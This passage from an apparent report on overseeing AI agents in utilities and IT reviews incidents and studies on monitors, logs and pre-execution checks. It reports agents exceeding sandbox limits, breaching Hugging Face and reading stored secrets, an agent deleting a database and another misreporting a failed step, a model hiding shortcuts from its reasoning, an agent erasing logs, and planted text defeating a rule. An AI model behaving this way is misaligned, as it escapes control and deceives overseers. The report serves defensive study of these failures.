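In its first statement on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the activity. The technical report that OpenAI published later gives a fuller chronology, in which staff saw warning signs weeks before the breach and then missed the breach itself:

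- On about May 26, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet when it wasn't allowed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after a server that supplied software packages had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.
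- On July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the breach on July 20.

The June alert came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff investigated it and correctly identified the source of the activity, but they didn't see it as a reason to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response also didn't realise how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

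Even after the July 19 alert at 12:03 UTC, responders took about five and a half hours to begin shutting down the test runs, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of the underlying machines. This activity was separate from the Hugging Face breach, but it shows how much an agent can do while people decide how to respond.

The breach is also some of the best evidence for live monitoring. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). An agent that makes thousands of failed attempts gives a monitor many chances to catch it, whereas the agent at PocketOS gave almost none. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.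 The system hadn't been running during the tests. OpenAI did this check itself, and the result doesn't show how many harmless actions the system would also have flagged.

### Why people noticed late

A harmful command can look legitimate because it comes with valid credentials. Railway's system received a deletion request with a valid access token and, according to Abdelwahab, treated it like one from any customer's script. Kiro also acted through an engineer's role. In a control room, a harmful command from an operator's own agent would come from an approved account in the right format, so it wouldn't set off an alarm for unauthorised access.

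Unusual behaviour can reveal the problem instead, but only if staff know what normal behaviour looks like. On June 27, OpenAI's responders were looking at agents scanning a network, which would be alarming from accounting software but is roughly what one expects in a hacking test. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy argues in an opinion piece for POWER that infrastructure operators should establish a baseline of normal behaviour before a crisis. His company sells industrial security, but the advice is reasonable. It is probably easier to follow on a control network, where the same devices exchange similar messages all day, than in a research laboratory. But a newly installed agent has no history to compare with, and the operator may have bought it to handle unusual conditions.

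Someone also has to be watching. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. On DseWiki, only the moderator seems to have been watching in the first weeks. A large grid control room has staff at all hours, but a small water company may have one person on call at night.

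Agents can also mislead the people watching them by treating a failed step as a success. In July 2025, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI tried to create a folder for a user's files. The command failed, but the agent assumed the folder existed and tried to move the files into it, overwriting one file with the next. Anyone following the agent's messages would have thought the job was going well. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, most failed runs ended without an error message. At a waterworks, an agent might report a valve closed because it had sent the command to close it, even though the valve had stuck. A separate position sensor would show that the valve hadn't closed.

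Sometimes the damage appears outside the systems that the agent's owner monitors. OpenAI's alerts covered its own network, but the most serious harm was on Hugging Face's. Something similar could happen on a power grid if one utility's agent opens a line and the current shifts to a neighbouring utility's line. The neighbour would see the overload first but couldn't stop the agent, so the two control rooms would need a quick way to contact each other.

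### What organisations do when an agent exceeds its scope

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked 418 IT and security professionals what happens at their organisations when an agent goes beyond its defined scope. Token Security, a US security company, commissioned the online survey. According to The Paypers, 38% said a person must approve the action, 24% said it must be logged, and 11% said a system blocks it automatically.

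A required approval or an automatic block could have saved the PocketOS database, which a log entry would not have done, but only if the system detected that the agent was exceeding its scope. The access token had permission to delete the volume, even though nobody had meant the agent to do so. An organisation that defines scope only by an account's permissions would have treated the deletion as normal.

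The survey also suggests that organisations overestimate their ability to monitor agents. While 68% of respondents were confident in that ability, many had discovered agents they didn't know they had, and 41% had done so more than once. Nearly two-thirds reported an agent-related incident in the past year, and 43% of those said it had disrupted operations.

None of those who reported an incident said it had caused no material harm. Monitoring surely catches some mistakes before they cause harm, so respondents may have counted only the harmful ones. If so, the survey can't show how often monitoring succeeds. Token Security may benefit if the results worry potential customers. The figures describe companies' IT systems in general, and a utility could have much stricter rules for its control network.

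### How much time a power grid leaves

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. The expert panel investigating for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to a chain of disconnections caused by high voltage. The first large loss of generation, near Granada, came at 12:32:57. More plants disconnected over the next 20 seconds, taking the total loss above 2,000 MW. Many of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss raised it further, and more plants disconnected to protect their equipment. By 12:33:24, both countries' systems had collapsed, 27 seconds after the loss near Granada.

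No control-room operator could have diagnosed and stopped the fault in that time. The estimate of approvals in the previous section allowed five minutes for each alarm. Automatic systems did respond within seconds, but their response didn't suit the fault. They disconnected customers, which is the standard defence when a grid has too little generation. This helps balance generation and demand, but it also tends to raise voltage, and it couldn't prevent the collapse.

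Operators had more time earlier. From about half an hour before the collapse, they saw power and voltage swinging back and forth across the grid, and they promptly changed how lines were connected and reduced exports to calm the swings. This worked, but it also raised the voltage, which moved the system closer to a different limit. An operator correcting an agent's mistake could do the same, so a monitoring plan needs a way to check the correction.

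The blackout of August 14, 2003 developed much more slowly. At 14:14, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without alerting the operators. For more than an hour, they took the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. Three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. The uncontrolled cascade began just before 16:06 and was largely over by 16:13.

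FirstEnergy's operators therefore had nearly two hours between the alarm failure and the cascade to cut off the 1,500 MW of demand mentioned earlier. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the operator who took the call had seen no alarm for it. Computer staff restarted the servers that had failed, but they didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

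The DseWiki moderator and FirstEnergy's neighbour each saw part of a problem they had no power to fix. The 2003 case also shows why a monitoring system needs its own monitor. A common method is to have the alarm software send a short signal every few seconds to a separate device, which sounds an alarm if the signal stops. The operator can do the same for the program that watches an AI agent, so that staff don't assume the agent is behaving well when the program has stopped working.

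In both blackouts, people had a realistic chance to intervene only during the slow stage before the cascade began. An AI agent could give the command that starts a cascade, and then that slow stage may never happen. On a grid already close to a limit, one badly chosen switching command could leave operators only seconds to respond.

### Where monitoring has time to work

Much of the damage that an agent could do to equipment is slow. Transformers are a good example, because heat gradually weakens the paper that insulates their windings. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to transformer loading gives a rule for ordinary insulating paper:

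*ageing rate = 2^((T − 98) ÷ 6)*

Here T is the temperature in degrees Celsius at the hottest point of the winding, and a rate of 1 is normal ageing. If an agent schedules loads so that this point stays at 110 degrees, the ageing rate is 2², or 4, and the transformer uses up four months of insulation life every month. An engineer who reviews temperatures monthly would find the problem after the transformer had lost no more than three extra months of life. If nobody looked for five years, the transformer would have aged 20 years. Neither loss can be reversed, but the one found within a month is small enough to accept.

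Gradual drift in a setting can also leave plenty of time to act, but it is easy to overlook. For example, if an agent raises the pressure in a water main by 0.02 bar a day, starting from 5 bar, and old joints begin to leak at 6 bar, weekly reviewers have seven chances to catch the problem in the 50 days before the leaks begin. A reviewer who compares each week only with the one before sees a rise of less than 3% every time and may never object, while one who compares with the original 5 bar sees a 14% rise after five weeks. Reviewers therefore need a fixed reference that the agent can't change.

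Some mistakes do no harm until something else goes wrong. If an agent sets a relay's threshold too high, the line works normally until the next fault, when the relay fails to disconnect it. The time to harm therefore depends on when that fault happens to occur. Suppose the line has one fault a year on average and the wrong setting can appear at any time. If software compares the relay's settings with the approved ones every day, the wrong setting lasts half a day on average, and the chance of a fault in that time is about 0.14% (0.5 ÷ 365). With a monthly comparison, the chance is about 4%. Once the software exists, comparing daily costs little more than comparing monthly, so daily comparison is a good use of monitoring.

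These examples all depend on the plant measuring the right thing and on someone comparing the measurements with a limit. If no one records a transformer's temperature, it can age at four times the normal rate for years without anyone knowing. Slow damage can also end in sudden failure, as when a weakened joint bursts, so operators have only until then to notice the damage and stop it.

### What incident collections leave out

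Collections of incidents can't show how often monitoring catches an agent's mistakes. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. Cyera, a company that sells data security, counts 188 cases of agents causing damage without an attacker in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. The difference probably reflects what each collection includes more than how often agents fail.

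An incident reaches a collection only if someone notices it, connects it to an agent and makes it public. The PocketOS deletion was easily picked up because the founder's post drew millions of views, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page draws on press reports of it. A company that quietly restores a file has little reason to tell anyone, so collections miss many mistakes that monitoring caught in time, which makes monitoring look less effective than it is. They also miss harm that nobody has noticed yet, which makes discovery look faster than it is. Nobody knows which of these two gaps is larger.

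The wiki episode shows how incomplete the count can be. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds are small, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers haven't been able to connect most of the sites to a company.

Even when an incident is recorded, the details can be wrong. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for the wiki episode, both with AI-generated summaries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. The episode began in May 2026. Anyone who used these entries to measure how long discovery took would be wrong by two or three years and would count one event twice.

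None of the four incidents damaged physical equipment, and there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent doing so in a power, water or transport system. The incident types Mawson lists from the Vienna database are all digital: deleted files and databases, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. Simonovich describes the recent breaches by escaped agents as near-misses for infrastructure operators, which is a reasonable warning about intrusion but not evidence that an operator's own agent has caused an outage.

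The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because few utilities are known to let agents control equipment and most have had no duty to report an agent's mistakes. A large outage would be hard to hide. When saboteurs attacked a substation near Cologne, they knocked 4,200 MW of generation offline (Machine, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid*, 2026), and the attack was soon in the news. Smaller damage could easily go unnoticed. If an agent ran a pump too hard and its bearing failed a year early, the maintenance crew might well record it as ordinary wear.

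## What logs and reviews can establish afterwards

Suppose the crew replacing that bearing does suspect the agent and asks for its log. An investigator then has to find out what the agent did to the pump, why it did it, and who is responsible for the damage. The case for monitoring relies on this step, because operators can learn from small failures only if they find the causes. An investigator can usually tell from a good log what an agent did, but will find it harder to establish causes and responsibility, especially when several agents share a job.

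### Several agents, one mistake

In the May 2026 guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies describe a group of agents that approves payments or updates records and gets something wrong. One agent plans the job, one looks up information and one makes the changes. Afterwards it is hard to tell which of them, or which design choice, caused the error. The agencies made up this scenario and wrote mainly about IT, so it doesn't show how often such cases happen. But the same thing could happen to a utility's equipment records, as in this invented version:

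1. An engineer asks the planning agent to update the records of 40 power lines. The planner's log shows the request and 40 smaller tasks.
2. The planner asks the retrieval agent for each line's rating. For one line, the retrieval agent finds an old manual that gives 100 MW and a recent inspection report that gives 80 MW. It answers "100 MW", and its log shows the answer but not where it came from.
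3. The execution agent enters 100 MW in the database. Its log shows a valid instruction from the planner and a successful change.
4. Three weeks later, a pre-execution check relies on the new figure and releases a switching command that puts 90 MW on the line. A worn joint overheats and fails.

The investigator starts with the switching command and finds that the check followed its rule. The database shows that the execution agent changed the rating. From the agents' logs, the investigator can trace the change back to the planner and then to the retrieval agent, where the record ends with a number and no explanation. Every log is accurate, but the fault could lie with the retrieval agent for its choice of document, the planner for not asking for the latest inspection, or whoever let a single lookup change a safety limit.

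Real audit trails can be longer than the one in this example. The agencies warn that agents may start sub-agents that operators can't always see, and that tools may act outside what the monitoring system covers. If the retrieval agent had used an outside search service, the operator might have a record of the question and the answer, but no record of how the service chose that answer.

The logs are also very large. To show what information a model had when it acted, an operator has to store all the text the model received, much of which repeats from one step to the next. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and receives 10,000 words before each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 hours to read one day's log.

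### Misuse under a trusted identity

An attacker can also leave a log that looks normal. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The log shows a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work, which delays detection.

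Giving each agent its own identity lets investigators see which agent sent a command, but not whether an attacker influenced it. The entry "agent G2 opened branch 7 under work order 5520" is true whether a maintenance planner wrote the whole order or an attacker added a line to it. To tell which happened, the investigator needs the text the agent read and an earlier copy of the work order.

The agent may also destroy the evidence. The agencies describe a hypothetical insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both, so it installs the patch and deletes the log entries, which chained hashes can't restore.

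### What a sample misses

Since nobody can read everything, a reviewer may read a random sample. A reviewer who checks 5% of an agent's actions has a 95% chance of missing a single harmful one. If there are k harmful actions, the chance of missing them all is

*0.95^k*

The agent in the earlier example made 1,000 setpoint changes a day, two of them wrong. A reviewer who checks 50 changes each day has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of that day's errors. The chance of having seen at least one error is about even after a week, when the agent has made 14, and 95% after 30 days. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to learn that an agent keeps making the same mistake, but a poor way to find a single bad command, such as one that opened the wrong breaker.

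The reviewer also has to recognise a harmful action when they see it. In the office-task experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a full log still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. If a control-room reviewer missed the same share, the chance of catching a single harmful action would fall from 5% to about 3.4%.

Reviewers gain more from choosing which actions to read than from reading slightly faster. If 20 of the day's 1,000 actions open or close breakers, a reviewer with time for 50 can read all 20 and sample 30 of the rest. The chance of checking any particular setpoint change then drops from 5% to about 3%. This works only if the operator sorts actions correctly. A change to a relay's threshold could be classed as a routine setting even though it might leave a line unprotected.

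### Software that checks every record

Software can read the whole log and flag whatever breaks a rule. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in October by replaying recordings of agents through MonPoly, which checks a sequence of events against rules written in formal logic. No agent ran during the test. The recordings were mostly of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and came from three public collections that researchers use to study agent safety.

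The team wrote five general rules. Each requires an approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending information out, or changing a device or setting. In words, the rule for deletions is

*for every action a, if a is destructive, an approval of a must come before it*

| Recordings | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
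| AgentDojo: successful attacks on GPT-4o through planted instructions | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 |
| AgentDojo, banking tasks only | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| STAC: series of innocent-looking steps that end in harm | 71.8% of 483 | None in the collection |
| R-Judge: varied records of safe and unsafe behaviour | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

The rules caught most of the attacks in AgentDojo and STAC, but the false alarms would make them hard to use. Suppose one in 1,000 runs, or attempts at a task, is harmful. At the overall AgentDojo rates, only about one in 420 flagged runs would be harmful, which is little more than twice the rate among runs picked at random. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could help people choose what to review, but shouldn't be used to block actions.

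The detection rate on R-Judge is low for a different reason. Many of its unsafe cases involve bad advice or leaked private information, so the harm is in the meaning of the text, while the sequence of actions looks normal.

Most of the false alarms came from missing information. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo recordings contains an approval, because the user gives the task at the start and never speaks again. A rule requiring approval for deletions therefore flagged every deletion. None of the three collections has timestamps or a structured record of the system's state before and after each action, so the team couldn't use them to test a rule such as "no more than two switching operations in six hours".

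Agents' records can contain more detail than this. The team also examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used. In τ-bench, the agent has to ask the customer before changing anything, and 52.5% of the recordings contain a clear approval before the change. τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so the team couldn't measure detection on it.

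More specific rules did better. One flagged a payment only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule cut the share of harmless GPT-4o banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but it also cut detection of attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. The GPT-4o sample had only 25 harmless runs, but across all the models in the collection, the rule removed the flags from 75 of 700 harmless runs.

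An attacker can exploit a rule that trusts the record. When the team planted a line of text that made the attacker's account look like a known payee, 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged got past it. The team then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted text worked after that, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat it. Similarly, a utility could accept a power line's rating only from a query to its equipment database, never from the text of a work order.

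These results come from ordinary IT tasks. The team also wrote an event log for an imaginary building, and MonPoly correctly flagged a compressor that started four hours after its damper opened, when the rule allowed at most three. This test shows that the software can apply timing rules to equipment, but it is little evidence of how accurate it would be in a real plant. A control room may have better records than the benchmarks do, since SCADA systems commonly store times and readings and planned switching often has a written order, but someone still has to link those records to the agent's commands.

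### Why an agent's reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text may leave out what influenced the action, so an investigator who takes it as the explanation could be misled.

A mistake at Google shows how much a model's written reasoning can differ from its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score without doing the task properly, to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

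Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its actual work rose by 26%. In a similar run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty had probably taught it to stop mentioning them.

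This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages don't apply directly to an agent a utility might buy. But even at the start of the run, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned. A utility that rents a model is also unlikely to find out whether its developer made a similar mistake.

An agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second language model read the reasoning of an agent doing programming tasks. This could catch far more cheating than watching the agent's actions and outputs alone. An investigator can also use the reasoning as a source of leads. For example, if the agent wrote that a note in the work order told it to open the line, the investigator can look for that note. There may have been a note even if the agent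 didn't mention one.

An agent's own explanation afterwards is weaker evidence still. The founder of PocketOS published what he called a written confession from the agent that had deleted his database. When a model is asked why it did something, it can read the conversation and the log, but it has no record of the calculations that produced the command. It works out a plausible explanation from the text, and another model given the same text might write a similar one.

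### Repeating the run

A better way to test a cause is to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. An investigator can connect the same model to a simulated plant, give it the same text many times, and then repeat this with one suspicious sentence removed. If the agent opens branch 7 in 30 of 100 runs with the sentence and in none of 100 without it, the sentence almost certainly contributed. Nobody can run this experiment on a human operator. Running it on an agent requires the exact text the agent received, the model version and its settings, which is a strong reason to store them.

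One repeat shows very little, because a model's output is partly random. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent's actions can also vary with the other text it has in view and with changes in its surroundings. If a failure happens in a share p of runs, the chance that n repeats all go well is

*(1 − p)^n*

If a failure happens in one run in 100, an investigator who repeats the run 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. The investigator needs about 300 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 3,000 if it happens in one run in 1,000.

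Those figures hold only if every repeat starts from the original conditions. By the time of the investigation, the vendor may have withdrawn the model, or a sensor that briefly gave a wrong reading may be working again. The simulated plant may also respond differently from the real one. A long series of successful repeats therefore doesn't prove that the agent wasn't at fault.

A pre-execution check with fixed rules is much easier to investigate than the agent, because anyone who has the command and the plant data can rerun it and get the same result. The operator can therefore find out why the check allowed a command, even if nobody can tell why the agent proposed it.

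### The November 2026 outages

People can agree on the records and still disagree about the cause. In mid-November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within about a week. The FAA's network fault halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. According to AP's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that they were linked or caused by attackers.

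The Week nevertheless ran the headline *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026). AP describes a less direct role for AI in such failures. AI tools are finding new flaws in software, organisations are racing to patch them before hackers can use them, and hurried patches can cause new faults.

A log of software changes can show which update came just before a failure, but it can't settle whether AI "caused" the failure if AI found a flaw, a manager cut short the testing of the patch and an engineer installed it. After a hurried update to a utility's relays, the vendor, the manager and the AI's developer could each blame someone else.

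Investigators may also need records from long before an outage. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. Logs from the week of the outage could show the server upgrade that failed, but not when the defect arrived.

### What better logging can fix

Better logging would have helped a great deal in the line-rating case. The six agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents, which would have saved the investigator from piecing together three separate logs. They also want agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from, which would have led the investigator straight to the old manual. When one agent delegates work to another, the system should record who granted the authority and when it expires.

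Other recommendations deal with tampering and false reports. Deleting log entries should require a person's approval, and independent monitoring systems should compare agents' reports with the system logs.

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event. The table applies them to the opening of branch 7, with invented entries.

| Fields | Example | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
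| Time, session | 02:14:07, session 881 | When it happened and which job it belonged to |
| Actor, tool, action, object, recipient | Agent G2 uses the switching tool to send "open branch 7" to a substation controller | What the agent did |
| Source, trust domain | Work order 5520, from the business network | Where the instruction came from and how far to trust it |
| Approval | Approval 310 | Which approval, if any, covered the command |
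| State before, state after | Parallel line at 45 MW, then at 90 MW | What changed on the grid |

All of this information is available when the agent calls the tool, so recording it takes little extra work. But the approval field will stay empty unless the operator gives someone a chance to approve the action.

Even a perfect log wouldn't make an agent's written reasoning reliable or guarantee that a test would reproduce a rare failure. It also wouldn't establish who is responsible. The log might show that a vendor supplied the retrieval agent, an engineer requested the update and a manager approved the system's design, but someone has to judge which of them should have prevented the error. The agencies advise organisations to settle legal accountability and ownership of risks in their policies, which is easier to do before an accident.

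They recommend investigating with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which looks for the causes of an incident in the whole system and not just in one faulty part. In the line-rating case, investigators would ask why one lookup could change a safety limit, why nobody had to approve the change, and why the inspectors' lower figure hadn't already replaced the old one.

The operator can fix all three weaknesses without learning why the model used the old manual. People can therefore learn from a failure even when part of its cause remains unknown, but an incomplete explanation may be less useful to an insurer deciding who pays for the burnt joint.

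## Whether preventive checks can be complete and accurate enough

It is better to stop a harmful command before it takes effect, since investigators can't always explain it afterwards. To do that, a check has to cover every action, classify each one correctly, and still leave the agent useful. Most evidence on how well checks do this comes from ordinary IT, where agents have many more ways to act than they need in a control room.

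### Which actions a check can see

A check that sits between an agent and its tools can miss whatever the agent does by another path. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) listed 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect, and worked out which of them each of eight arrangements of controls could check. The arrangements ranged from no control to a control in the kernel, the core of an operating system, through which programs reach files and the network.

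| Where the control is | Paths it checks | Paths blocked outright | Paths that depend on the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway for all tools, with direct network access blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| That permission system plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
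| Rule engine inside the agent software | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

The team then ran 15 test actions under each arrangement, using real agent software and real control products, and compared each product's records with those of an independent sensor in the kernel. A script replayed the actions without an AI model, so the tests did not measure how an agent would behave. The actions covered only four of the 15 paths. On those four, the gateways and the controls inside the agent software checked what the team had predicted they would check. The figures for the other 11 paths come only from analysis.

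A permission system and a gateway together checked every tool call, but eight of the 15 actions still took effect unchecked. The kernel product also missed eight, because it watched only some of the events that pass through the kernel. The table therefore shows the most that a control in each position could check, and a particular product may check much less.

Combining several controls may still leave some actions unchecked, because five of the paths don't pass through any control outside the kernel. A kernel control covers more actions but has less information about them. It can detect that a program opened a file, but not which tool or job the program was working for.

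Better rules can't stop harmful actions that take a path the check doesn't cover. A check that covers 60% of harmful actions and detects 99% of those stops only about 59% of all harmful actions. An operator may do better by removing paths than by trying to check them all. An agent that can't run its own programs, and whose only connection is to the tool broker, leaves far fewer than 15 paths to check.

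### What rare harm does to accuracy

A check can examine an action and still misclassify it, and when harmful actions are rare, it can block far more safe actions than harmful ones. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, and a check catches 99% of harmful actions but wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones. On average, the check would block about 100 safe actions a day, or about 100 for each harmful action it stops.

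In general, if h is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the share of harmful actions the check catches, and f is the share of safe actions it blocks,

*share of blocks that are correct = (h × d) ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)*

In this example, just under 1% of blocks would be correct. Catching every harmful action instead of 99% of them would barely change that figure. For half of the blocks to be correct, the share of harmless actions blocked by mistake would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) credits this argument to Stefan Axelsson, who applied it to the detection of computer intruders in 2000.

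Many tests of agent monitors don't show how often alerts would be false in practice, because they contain far more attacks than an operator would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One detector they built would rank a hijacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time, but if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. These detectors reviewed finished sessions, but the same arithmetic applies to checks that block actions before they happen.

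Detectors that learn from examples may also fail in a new setting. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark, and none did better than chance on another. A utility that buys such a detector would therefore need to test it on records from its own agent.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a check in daily use, an AI classifier that judges a coding agent's actions before they take effect. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. At those rates, if one action in 10,000 were harmful, the classifier would make about 48 false blocks for each harmful action it caught. Its quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the second stage led to far fewer false blocks but let more overreaching actions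 through.

Fixed rules produce a different kind of error. A faulty rule blocks the same safe command every time, as the inaccurate baggage gate did in the airline tests. Engineers can remove all of those false blocks with one correction once they notice the mistake. They have to audit each rule separately, because an average over all the rules would hide a bad one.

Frequent false blocks can weaken a check. If reviewing each one takes five minutes, 100 a day take more than eight hours, and tired reviewers may start to approve everything. They may also write exceptions so that the rule stops blocking those actions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of security rules. It cites a study of a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Nearly half of the alerts were correct matches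 on activity that had a legitimate business reason, which is the kind of activity staff write exceptions for. Exceptions that each make sense at the time can together let a harmful action through.

### Refusing actions based on outdated information

An agent takes time to decide, and the system may change in the meantime. For example, an agent might read that the line parallel to branch 7 is in service, and a crew might disconnect that line before the agent's command arrives. A check could refuse any command based on old information, but it would also refuse safe commands, because most changes don't affect whether a particular command is safe.

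Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this with 16 computing operations, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. In each test, another program changed something after the agent had read the data but before the agent's own change took effect. Some of these changes made the agent's action unsafe, while others, such as an update to an audit note, left it safe. The team compared three conditions that a check could require before allowing the action.

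| What the check requires | Harmless changes that led to a refusal | Unforeseen hazards it missed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 2 |
| The record in question has not changed | 80% | 2 |
| The facts that make the action safe are still true | 0% | 5 |

All three checks stopped every unsafe action when the written conditions covered the danger. The most specific check did this with no false blocks, but it missed all five hazards that its conditions left out, such as an expired approval. The cruder checks caught three of those five only because the record had changed. An operator can therefore get very accurate checks by describing exactly what makes a command safe, but then has to be confident that the description is complete.

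The cruder checks wrongly blocked more attempts when harmless changes were more common. In a test with 16 programs writing to the database at once, Zheng and colleagues raised the share of harmless changes from 10% to 70%. The share of all attempts wrongly blocked by the check on the record's version rose from 4.8% to 45.5%. Grid measurements change every few seconds, so a check that blocked a command after any change would block nearly every command.

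The timing of the check also matters. When the program read the conditions, approved the action and only then made the change, an intervention could occur between the reading and the change. When interventions were timed to do this, the check was no better than having none, and 45.5% of decisions led to unsafe changes, compared with at most 0.2% when the timing was random. A database can close this gap by locking a record while changing it, but grid operators can't hold customers' demand constant, so a check on physical commands needs fresh readings and some margin for what might change before the breaker opens.

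### Blocking actions without finishing tasks

The survey by Dantas and colleagues, mentioned earlier, describes an experiment in which blocking nearly all unsafe actions still left very few tasks completed both safely and correctly. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment, in which two small models made 2,970 attempts at airline and retail customer-service tasks. In one design, the agent acted freely. In another, the same model that proposed each action also played a second role, in which it compared the action with the written policy and could send it back for revision.

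In the retail tasks, the checker intercepted 94% of the rule-breaking proposals from one of the models. In most of the settings, the agents completed under 5% of tasks correctly and without any violation. The table compares the agents with and without the check.

| Model and tasks | Completed safely without the check | Completed safely with it | Completed unsafely with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
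| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The agents almost never completed a task safely, even when nothing blocked them. Safe completion stayed the same or rose slightly with the check, so the experiment doesn't show that blocking stopped tasks that would otherwise have been completed safely. Dantas and colleagues summarise the finding as enforcement reducing safe success, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. They give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single, unreplicated study.

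The low figures have two main causes. First, the models often invented customer or order numbers instead of looking them up, which accounted for more than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures in the retail tasks. The checker read the conversation as text, so it had trouble telling an invented number from one that a tool had returned. Second, the agents failed to find a safe alternative after a refusal in nearly 85% of cases. They repeated themselves or stalled instead, and giving them more turns barely helped.

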